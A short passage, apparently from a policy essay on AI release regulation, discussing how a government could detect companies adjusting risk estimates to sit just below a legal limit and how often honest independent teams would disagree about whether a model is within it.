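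The government would also need to know whether companies adjust their estimates once a limit has consequences. It could pay an independent team to estimate the same risks without telling the team where the limit is. If the companies' figures were often just below the limit and the independent figures were spread on both sides of it, the companies would probably be adjusting their inputs. Few models released each year would be close to a limit, so collecting enough cases might take several years.

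Even honest teams will disagree about whether a model's risk is within the permitted limit. If a model has a third of the permitted risk, and two teams each have a 5 per cent chance of overestimating that risk more than tenfold, they will disagree about a third of the time, assuming their errors are independent and log-normal. If each team instead had a 5 per cent chance of overestimating it more than threefold, they would disagree about one time in ten. A government could decide in advance how much disagreement it will tolerate, and use the limit to block a release only if independent teams disagree less often than that.
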